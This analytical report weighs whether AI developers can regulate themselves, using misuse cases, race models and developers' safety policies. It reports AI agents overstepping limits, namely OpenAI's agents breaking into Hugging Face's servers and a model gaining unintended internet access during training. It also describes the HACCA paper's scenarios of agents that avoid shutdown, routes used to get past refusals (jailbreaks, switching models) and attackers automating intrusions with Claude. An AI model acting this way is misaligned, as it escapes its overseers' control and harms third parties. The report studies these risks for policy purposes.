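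Both campaigns used a closed model, and both got past its safeguards. Anthropic could stop them because they ran on its service, but in each case it did so after the attackers had taken data.

### How the same methods spread in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic had described autonomous attack methods used by one suspected state group. By September 2026, it had found them in every class of attacker it investigated, including individual political activists.

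One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used Claude at every stage, while its human operators mainly adjusted the automated workflows. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another part of that operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours. A single French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that manages political campaigns.

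These figures can't simply be added up. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical. Most of the losses are stolen records, which have no agreed price, though one criminal asked between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic assesses how much AI added to operations by looking at their speed, scale and depth, but it has no matching group of attackers who worked without AI to compare them with.

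All the cyberattacks used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models and attributes this to their safeguards. That is plausible, but Mythos was also never open to the general public, so fewer people could have misused it. Attackers still did a good deal of damage with models below the frontier, and open-weight models have since matched some of those models on tests.

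### Biology-related misuse of Claude

Evidence about hacking can't be applied to biology, because a biological attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and a single success could kill very many people. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five biology cases and is, as far as the company knows, the first such disclosure by any private company. The users were working scientists who had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and several had links to state-supported research. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm.

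| Subject of the research | Help from Claude | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Later editing of research documents | Blocked the original requests; the users' platform then sent such requests to more permissive models |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Mostly clerical help with analysis and study design over several weeks | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
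| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block the work, which focused on weakening the virus |
| Venom compounds, with medical aims | A catalogue of compounds and software to optimise them | Largely let the work proceed |
| Redesigned toxins for a national programme | Computational design and progress reports | Largely let the work proceed |

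All five cases used closed models, and Anthropic reports no attack arising from any of them. Claude's help ranged from editing documents to real research assistance. In the smallpox-related case, it drafted the whole application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design, though researchers still chose the subjects and set Claude its tasks. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

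The disclosure is evidence about N in the formula, because it shows that people at institutions of concern want help from the best models and will go to some trouble to get it. It is weak evidence about p, because nobody knows whether any of the projects could have produced a weapon or how much Claude sped them up. Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

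Laboratory tests do not fill this gap. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. That is a reason for caution, but it does not provide a probability to use in an estimate.

The first case in the table also bears on whether developers can act alone. When Claude refused, the platform's developer built a system that passed the request to another company's model. Claude's safeguards kept its contribution small, but the researchers could still turn to the other model.

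### Highly autonomous cyber agents

A 2026 paper on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs, describes a possible next stage of misuse. It defines a HACCA as a fully autonomous system that can plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Such a system would perform at the level of a sophisticated criminal group and possibly an intelligence agency. It would also have to maintain its own computers, coordinate many copies of itself, obtain money and computing power, avoid shutdown and improve its methods.

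According to the paper, states are likely to use HACCAs first, because they already compete through espionage and HACCAs would reduce their need for skilled labour. As costs fall and the components become standard products, criminals and less capable states would follow. An average criminal group might then have skills once limited to the US National Security Agency's elite hacking unit.

Some of this has begun. The 2025 espionage campaign was an early case of a state group leaving most of the work to AI agents, and by September 2026 Anthropic had seen criminals and activists do the same. These attackers bought, disguised or stole access to Claude, so they did not have to wait for an open-weight model with the same capability.

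The paper forecasts the first HACCAs for 2028–2030, which it offers as a reasonable guess based on a naive extrapolation of two trends. The length of software tasks that AI can complete was doubling every seven months, and the length of cyber tasks was doubling every eight. AISI later estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, which would bring the date forward. At a doubling time of eight months, a milestone three years away is 4.5 doublings away, which would take only about 21 months at AISI's faster rate.

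GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's hardened network in December 2026 supports the same conclusion. But the median run lasted about 15 hours and nobody was defending the network, whereas a HACCA would have to survive for weeks against people trying to remove it.

The paper's most serious scenarios have less evidence behind them. In one, an attack accidentally reaches systems connected to nuclear weapons. In another, operators lose control of their agents, which then sustain themselves and pursue their own objectives. The paper describes loss of control as more speculative than deliberate use, and as unlikely with early HACCAs. In the recorded cyberattacks, agents did what criminals and spies asked of them, so these attacks are little evidence for loss of control.

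### A careless developer at the frontier

Major AI developers can be careless too, though discussions of careless actors tend to focus on small companies and inexperienced users. CBS News reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had failed to keep its agents off another company's computers, and Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in.

OpenAI is among the best-funded developers and had published a safety policy in 2023. The incident is therefore hard to explain by a lack of money or expertise, and it weakens the idea that dangerous carelessness will arrive only when less capable developers catch up. Their lag gives no protection when a leading developer is careless, because leading developers have the most capable agents.

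Comparing the world with and without a release also misses the damage an agent can cause while its developer still has sole control of it. One incident is not enough to estimate how often this will happen, but an estimate that counts only hostile users of published models will be too low.

Carelessness can also cause many failures at once. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a few popular open-weight models can reach the many products built on them. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% risk of a serious failure in a given year. If the risks are independent, about ten firms will fail each year. If all the firms depend on one model with a 1% chance each year of a serious flaw, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 fail together in about one year out of 100 and none fail in the others. Simultaneous failure is harder to insure against and easier to overlook until it happens.

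### Harm from interactions between agents

Agents increasingly work with other agents, so one developer's careless training might affect systems that another developer trained well. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned in October 2025 that agents which behave well individually can still cause harm together. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, an unintended 15-minute fall in US share prices that cost about $1 trillion and arose partly from trading algorithms reacting to one another.

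Agents can fail to coordinate, for example when several run the equipment in a pathogen laboratory and misunderstand one another about safety rules. Their goals can also conflict. SIPRI's researchers suggest that if one state's agents attack a network that another state's agents defend, each side may learn that more aggressive behaviour works better, and the exchange may escalate without anyone ordering it. Interacting agents might even learn to get around their developers' safeguards.

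Developers usually test their own models in isolation, so a model could pass and still behave badly among other companies' agents.

The evidence for harm between developers is still thin. The flash crash involved trading algorithms, not today's agents. In another cited experiment, groups of language models developed shared conventions without central coordination. That suggests agents can influence one another, but developing a shared convention is very different from attacking a hospital. One developer's weak agents could plausibly affect another's, but this evidence gives no estimate of the damage.

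A developer would have trouble answering the question alone, because the test requires other companies' agents. In 2025 SIPRI found no framework that required or even enabled laboratories to test for problems between each other's agents.

### Why most recorded misuse involves closed models

Every misuse case described above involved a closed model. Predicted mass attacks have also often not happened. For example, after two critical flaws in the web programming language PHP became public in October 2026, SC Media UK reported attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. A sceptic may conclude that open-weight models have added little harm and that a standard aimed at them would address the wrong problem.

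Much of this pattern depends on who can observe misuse. Anthropic can search its own records, and Anthropic (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That total includes accounts banned for breaking any of its terms, such as by connecting from an unsupported country, so it isn't a count of attacks. Developers can't produce even a rough figure like this for models that people run on their own machines.

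A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose attackers run 100 campaigns with closed models and 400 with open-weight models, and investigators identify the model in half of the closed-model campaigns but only 1% of the open-weight ones. The public record would then contain 50 closed-model cases and four open-weight cases. About 93% of recorded misuse would involve closed models, although 80% of actual misuse involved open-weight models. Under different assumptions, the same record could arise with hardly any open-weight misuse, so the record can't show which kind of model is misused more.

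Attackers' efforts to get access to Claude are better evidence for the sceptic. Some stole customers' access keys or bought them from resellers. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. These people could have downloaded a free, unmonitored model, so they presumably went to this trouble because Claude was better or easier to use. An inferior open-weight model added little to the risk from those attackers.

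But attackers showed that preference in the 2025 campaigns, when open-weight models were much weaker at hacking, and in Anthropic's latest cases, which end in August 2026, the month Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Attackers have more reason to switch to open-weight models as those models improve and closed services get better at refusing.

Tse and colleagues give a different reason to worry less. They expect misuse of frontier open weights to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because the largest models need expensive hardware and expertise. This argument is more convincing for retraining a model than for using one, since anyone can rent the hardware to run a model once. Tse and colleagues also note that one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with many others, who then need much less skill.

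The absence of mass attacks is better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. If open-weight models had doubled the number of break-ins at small firms, insurers and police could notice the increase without knowing which model the attackers used. But if disasters occur at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt), so a disaster that happens once in 50 years on average has a 94% chance of not occurring in a given three-year period. That risk could still account for most of the estimated harm if the disaster were a pandemic.

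Anthropic's report describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and bypass the requirement for court orders. Anthropic discovered the work because the consultant wrote the software with Claude, and it banned the account. The finished platform runs entirely on local models, so the ban did not affect it, and Anthropic cannot see how the service uses it.

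## Deciding whether developers can set their own standards

Anthropic banned the consultant's account in the Mali case, but the surveillance platform kept running on local models. A company that turns away risky business gains little if the customer can get the same help elsewhere. Supporters of a shared standard therefore argue that competition weakens the rules companies set for themselves, and that each additional competitor weakens them further.

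### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or careless with their next model. The payoffs below are invented and represent everything the developers care about, including profit and any harm to themselves.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is careless** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

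If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being careless. A gets 1 more by being careless whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are careless and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise to be careful doesn't change the payoffs. A common rule changes the choice only if the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty) exceeds 1. If inspectors catch one careless developer in four, the penalty has to exceed 4. The rule also has to bind both developers, because if it makes only A careful, A gets 0 and B gets 4.

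Real developers release models repeatedly, so they can punish each other without a regulator. Suppose each stays careful until the other is careless, and is then careless for good. Let d be the weight a developer gives to the next release relative to this one. Staying careful is worth 3/(1 − d). Carelessness is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + d/(1 − d). Staying careful is at least as good if d is at least 1/3, which is not a demanding condition. But this threshold assumes that B notices A's carelessness at once. If A can gain from carelessness in two rounds before B finds out, d has to be at least 0.58. And a developer who expects the next model to decide the competition will give later releases hardly any weight.

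### What happens when the winner takes everything

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that extreme case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI, which settles the outcome for everyone. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides who wins when μ is large, but when μ is small, a less capable team can make up the difference by cutting precautions.

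A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all teams start from the same s, a team that cuts its precautions by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it, so it gains e × s × x/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those victories are now less safe, which costs it x/n. The gain and the loss balance when

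s = μ/(n × e),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If hostility among the five falls to e = 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to 60%. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it loses little by making its own victory less safe.

How much care a team takes depends on what it knows about the other teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability sets s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)). If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader sets s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team. If the leader took more care than that, the second team would gain by cutting precautions and overtaking it. In both cases s cannot exceed 1. For two teams, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster.

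| Importance of skill (μ) and hostility (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that information increases the danger, because a team has more reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. In all three rows, teams with some information are in more danger than teams with none. But when teams already know their own capability, learning about their rivals' can raise the danger, lower it or leave it unchanged.

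Adding teams doesn't always raise the chance of disaster either. If μ = 1, hostility is only 0.1 and each team knows its own capability, a third team lowers the chance slightly, from 39.4% to 37.5%. This is because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and can take more precautions without falling behind. With five teams, the chance rises to 40.5%. The claim that more competitors raise the danger is therefore much stronger when rivals are hostile.

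### Whether publishing progress helps

In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI called this a step towards a shared measure of AI progress, and said it published the figures even though they were competitively sensitive.

AI companies know roughly how capable their own models are, so only the last two columns of the table apply to them. Publishing that information makes the race more dangerous if rivals are very hostile and skill matters a lot, but it can make the race safer if they are less hostile, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can take more care.

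OpenAI's main complaint, however, is that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The repeated game supports this complaint, since developers can only punish carelessness they can see. But perplexity measures only how capable a rival's model is, so developers can't use it to check how carefully the rival handles that model. A common measure of capability could still help to decide when stronger safeguards are due, which is how OpenAI proposes to use it.

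The published figures would be hard for a rival to act on anyway. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that they come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories.

### When cooperation becomes rational

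Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), ask what would have to change for a self-interested developer to choose care. They list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- The developer trusts that others will cooperate.
- Everyone gains more when all cooperate.
- A developer who cooperates alone loses less.
- A developer who exploits the others' cooperation gains less.
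- Everyone loses more when nobody cooperates.

In the two-developer game, trust is not enough to make care the better choice. If A believes that B will be careful with probability p, care is worth 3p to A and carelessness is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Carelessness is always worth 1 more, even if A is certain that B will be careful. If joint research on safeguards raises the payoff for mutual care from 3 to 5, care is worth 5p, and A should choose it whenever p is above one half. Evidence that B is careful can then change what A does.

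Askell and her co-authors recommend correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more scrutiny and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Developers could do much of this without a law. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, gave no details of the framework. Lawyers have warned that US competition law might treat such coordination as restricting output. Amodei therefore suggested that the US government consider an exemption for safety work, but Lehane thought none was necessary.

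### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a developer changing its own rules partly because of its rivals. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, whatever other companies do. It also publishes safety goals that it does not regard as hard commitments. More demanding measures are now recommendations for the whole industry. For example, GovAI notes that security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights now appears only among the recommendations.

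Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards that future models might need were also beyond what any one company could provide. The research organisation RAND, for instance, describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". Competition is only part of this explanation, because a developer with no rivals would still face inconclusive tests and unattainable security.

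The old policy also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to rivals. GovAI found that the 2023 version allowed this in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The next version broadened the exception to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now starts from weaker requirements, which it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead, instead of starting from strict ones that it could lower if rivals did less.

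According to an appendix to the policy, Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
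| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has not promised to delay if some competitors are careful and at least one is not, which leaves a large gap in these commitments. The gap widens as the number of competitors grows, because the second row requires evidence about all of them. For example, if each competitor independently had a 90% chance of making a strong safety argument, the chance that all of them would do so would be 73% with three competitors but only 35% with ten.

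Anthropic may still be careful where it has made no commitment. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other situations, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. These statements show rivals what Anthropic intends, but rivals cannot rely on them as they could on a commitment.

GovAI's analysts at first criticised Anthropic's change of policy but came to view it more positively. They reasoned that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They also thought it better for Anthropic to be candid about the limits of what one company will do than to make a promise it would probably break. But they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

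Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, so competition had so far weakened only its promises about future models. Self-regulation had also worked in one respect. As Anthropic hoped, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI wrote its own exception in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it may lower the safeguards it requires in an area such as biology or cybersecurity if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It then has to meet three conditions:

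- It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but the clause also restrains OpenAI. A company with no written rule could secretly lower its safeguards below its rival's. The clause also does not lead to endless reductions, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than those of the developer that prompted the change.

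The least careful developer can still lead others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3. The last condition would let OpenAI drop to 4. The requirement not to increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI applies it after the rival's release has made the world more dangerous. Compared with that higher risk, a large cut in safeguards may seem to add little danger, and OpenAI makes that judgement even though it benefits from the cut.

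The clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws, that it would continue to use the Preparedness Framework. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, applies the Preparedness Framework to GPT-6 Astra and links to the announcement of the April 2025 version. But the clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

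### What caution cost OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has also slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the models it was about to deploy. In reinforcement learning, models practise tasks and learn from the results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and that OpenAI said it would not pass this increase on to customers.

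Anthropic did not follow. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may have been true, but a company that only wanted to overtake OpenAI could have said the same, and outsiders had little way to tell the difference.

On 20 September one of OpenAI's models gained limited internet access during training, although OpenAI had meant to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had questioned whether disconnecting AI data centres would improve safety enough to justify the burden for a company that did it alone. OpenAI still chose to resume training without internet access, and Anthropic had started restricting its newest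 models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI said the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify, and argued for shared standards so that cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage. AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months allows a rough guess at the size of that disadvantage. If a pause delays a developer by exactly its own length, 11 days would leave the developer about 5% behind a rival that keeps going, measured by task length. According to InfoCom, Anthropic decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said that the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. By the same calculation, that delay would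 leave it about 18% behind.

The pauses are evidence against the strict version of the argument, in which a developer is careless whatever its rivals do. They are weaker evidence that developers will be careful enough. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed its own security failures, which a company has selfish reasons to fix, since an agent that breaks out can damage its systems and expose it to lawsuits. The pauses were also short. A developer that accepts a 5% loss might not accept a 50% loss, and no leading company has publicly faced that choice.

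OpenAI seems to doubt that pauses by single companies will be enough. In September, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would coordinate, although Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach.

### What employees of the companies say

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society might need more time, but that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing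 automated AI development.

The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They help decide how fast their companies move, so their account of the pressure is better evidence than an outsider's guess. That account also suits them, because it explains why they keep building systems they describe as dangerous.

They did not ask for an immediate pause, and not all of them thought companies must wait for governments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the US government gets involved.

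### Whether reputation, liability and customers are enough

Those who prefer to leave standards to developers can point out that the penalty in the two-developer game need not come from a regulator. If lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation reduce a careless developer's payoff by more than 1, even a selfish developer will choose to be careful. A business that gives an agent access to its bank accounts risks losing the money in them, so it may pay more for an agent from a supplier it trusts.

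Letting developers set their own standards works best when the harm would fall on their own customers. The victims of a cyberattack or a pandemic may never have bought anything from the developer, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. They can sue, but they have to show which model the attacker used, which is difficult if it ran on the attacker's own machine.

A company's ability to pay also limits how much liability can deter it. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company worth $65 billion that caused $300 billion of damage could pay for at most 22% of it. Its owners would lose their whole stake, but they would lose just as much in a disaster a quarter of the size, so liability gives them no extra reason to prevent the larger one.

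Reputation has had some effect. GovAI reports that Anthropic lost some people's trust by dropping its pause commitment, and that critics accused it of having made the commitment look more binding than it was. Anthropic made the change anyway, so it was evidently willing to accept the damage to its reputation.

### How a common rule can make things worse

Companies and governments have to agree on a common rule, and the least willing party may insist on a weak one. A weak rule can even reduce safety if developers who used to do more come to regard compliance as enough. In the two-developer game, the equivalent would be a rule that lets both developers call themselves careful while they collect the payoffs for carelessness. Legislators can reduce this danger by setting only a minimum and keeping developers liable for harm they cause even when they meet it. But a weak minimum cannot protect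 anyone from a developer that does no more than it requires.

A common rule can also keep newcomers out. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 2% of a $1 billion budget but 40% of a $50 million one. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI developer Cohere, has warned that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead and let them write the rules for everyone else. Cohere competes with those laboratories, so both he and they have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic itself recommends that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Doing so would answer part of the objection.

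The race model implies that, in most cases, fewer teams are safer. A rule that shut out newcomers might reduce the danger of a race but leave a few companies with more power and their customers with less choice. OpenAI acknowledged in its November statement that competition helps prevent this concentration of power. Someone who accepts the race model still has to decide how much competition to give up for safety.

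### Preventing misuse and slowing a race

Supporters of common standards often want both to prevent misuse after a capability has spread and to slow a race among the leading developers. In its November statement, OpenAI addresses both aims by asking for standards that protect cautious developers from a competitive disadvantage and limit misuse by third parties. *Pacing the Frontier* is about the race among developers.

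Misuse can become more likely with more developers even if they don't compete. Hostile users need only one supplier, so the harm depends heavily on the least careful developer. Suppose each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. A standard against misuse therefore has to cover developers several months behind the frontier, especially those that publish model weights. It can focus on release and access without slowing the leaders' research.

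A race among the leaders involves fewer companies, but rules to slow it have to apply before release. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers during internal testing, and the model in September was still in training, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late in both cases. A standard would have to cover training and internal use, and each leader would need some assurance that the others were complying.

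If the leading developers pause, dangerous capabilities may take longer to spread, but developers who don't pause can use the time to catch up. Better security and checks on distillation slow the spread to hostile users and also lengthen the leader's advantage. In the race model, this second effect helps because a leader with a longer lead can take more precautions.

The evidence that competition weakens developers' standards comes almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish detailed policies and explain changes to them. It therefore supports common rules for the leading developers better than for those behind them. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu, but was among the signatories for which METR found no published policy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether competition has weakened its standards or whether it ever had any.

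## Checking which developers a shared standard would reach

The most serious objection to a shared standard is that the developers who most need one will not sign it. If OpenAI and Anthropic accept strict rules and Z.ai does not, a user whom Claude refuses can download GLM-5.3 instead. Özcan and colleagues describe the same problem, in which one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with minimal testing. A standard with these gaps might burden the careful companies without protecting anyone.

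### How users switch between models

A user who wants help with an attack will probably start with the best model available. If it refuses, the user can reword the request or open another account, and then look for a model that will comply. That model has to be good enough for the task, and the user has to be able to pay for it and run it. Safeguards on the first model prevent harm only if the user gives up or fails at one of these steps.

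When one model refuses a request, it is often easy to find another that will accept it. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 when a commercial model refused to help it respond to the July break-in, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). An attacker could do the same. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the users' platform rerouted requests to more permissive models after Claude blocked them.

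There is also some evidence that attackers use open weights. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The finding does not show whether those hackers had first tried a closed model and been refused.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, compared how models respond to dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in these areas, so a user who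 switched to it would lose little capability.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did. But an open-weight model's refusal rate matters mainly for people who use it through a hosted service or lack the skill to modify the model.

A user whose request is refused may not even need an open-weight model. Some prompts, known as universal jailbreaks, defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects. According to The Next Web, the non-profit FAR.AI discovered hundreds of them in two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI. Both companies can fix such flaws, but only after they learn of them.

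### How much harm refusals prevent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to use the best model for an attack and 40% of them would succeed with its help. Without safeguards, 400 attacks succeed. Now suppose a standard makes the model refuse 90% of the 1,000 people, and 80% of those refused switch to another model.

If the substitute is just as good, 40 people still succeed with the original model and 288 succeed with the substitute. The total is 328, which is only 18% lower. If 10% of the people who use the substitute succeed, the total is 112, which is 72% lower.

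In general, the standard lowers the success rate by

r × (a − s × b),

where r is the share of users the best model refuses, a is the success rate with that model, s is the share of refused users who switch and b is the success rate with the substitute. The reduction is zero when everyone switches to an equally good model. It grows as b falls, so a standard for the leaders does most good when the outsiders' models are much worse.

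### When the substitute fails

Using a weaker substitute model handicaps an attacker more in long attacks than in short tasks. At the success rates in AISI's simulated network attack, an attacker would need an average of ten attempts to succeed once with Kimi K3 and fewer than two with Claude Mythos Preview. Each failed attempt also gives the victim a chance to notice the attack.

Price is seldom an obstacle. GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

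GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). That is far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most users have to rent data-centre chips or use a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can monitor requests and close accounts, so a standard could cover hosts even if the developer refused to sign.

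Smaller versions make this barrier less useful. Z.ai also published GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion parameters. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, lists 441,348 downloads of Flash by 2 September and 94,403 of the full model. Other people had already published compressed copies of the full model that are about a quarter of its size because they store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16.

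### The arithmetic of partial coverage

Suppose each of n developers has an independent chance p of a disastrous release over some period. The chance that none has such a release is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Developers | Chance of at least one disastrous release |
|---|---|
| 4 developers at 5% | 18.5% |
| 20 developers at 5% | 64.2% |
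| 18 developers at 1%, two outsiders at 5% | 24.7% |
| 18 developers at 1%, two outsiders at 30% | 59.1% |
| 20 developers at 1% | 18.2% |

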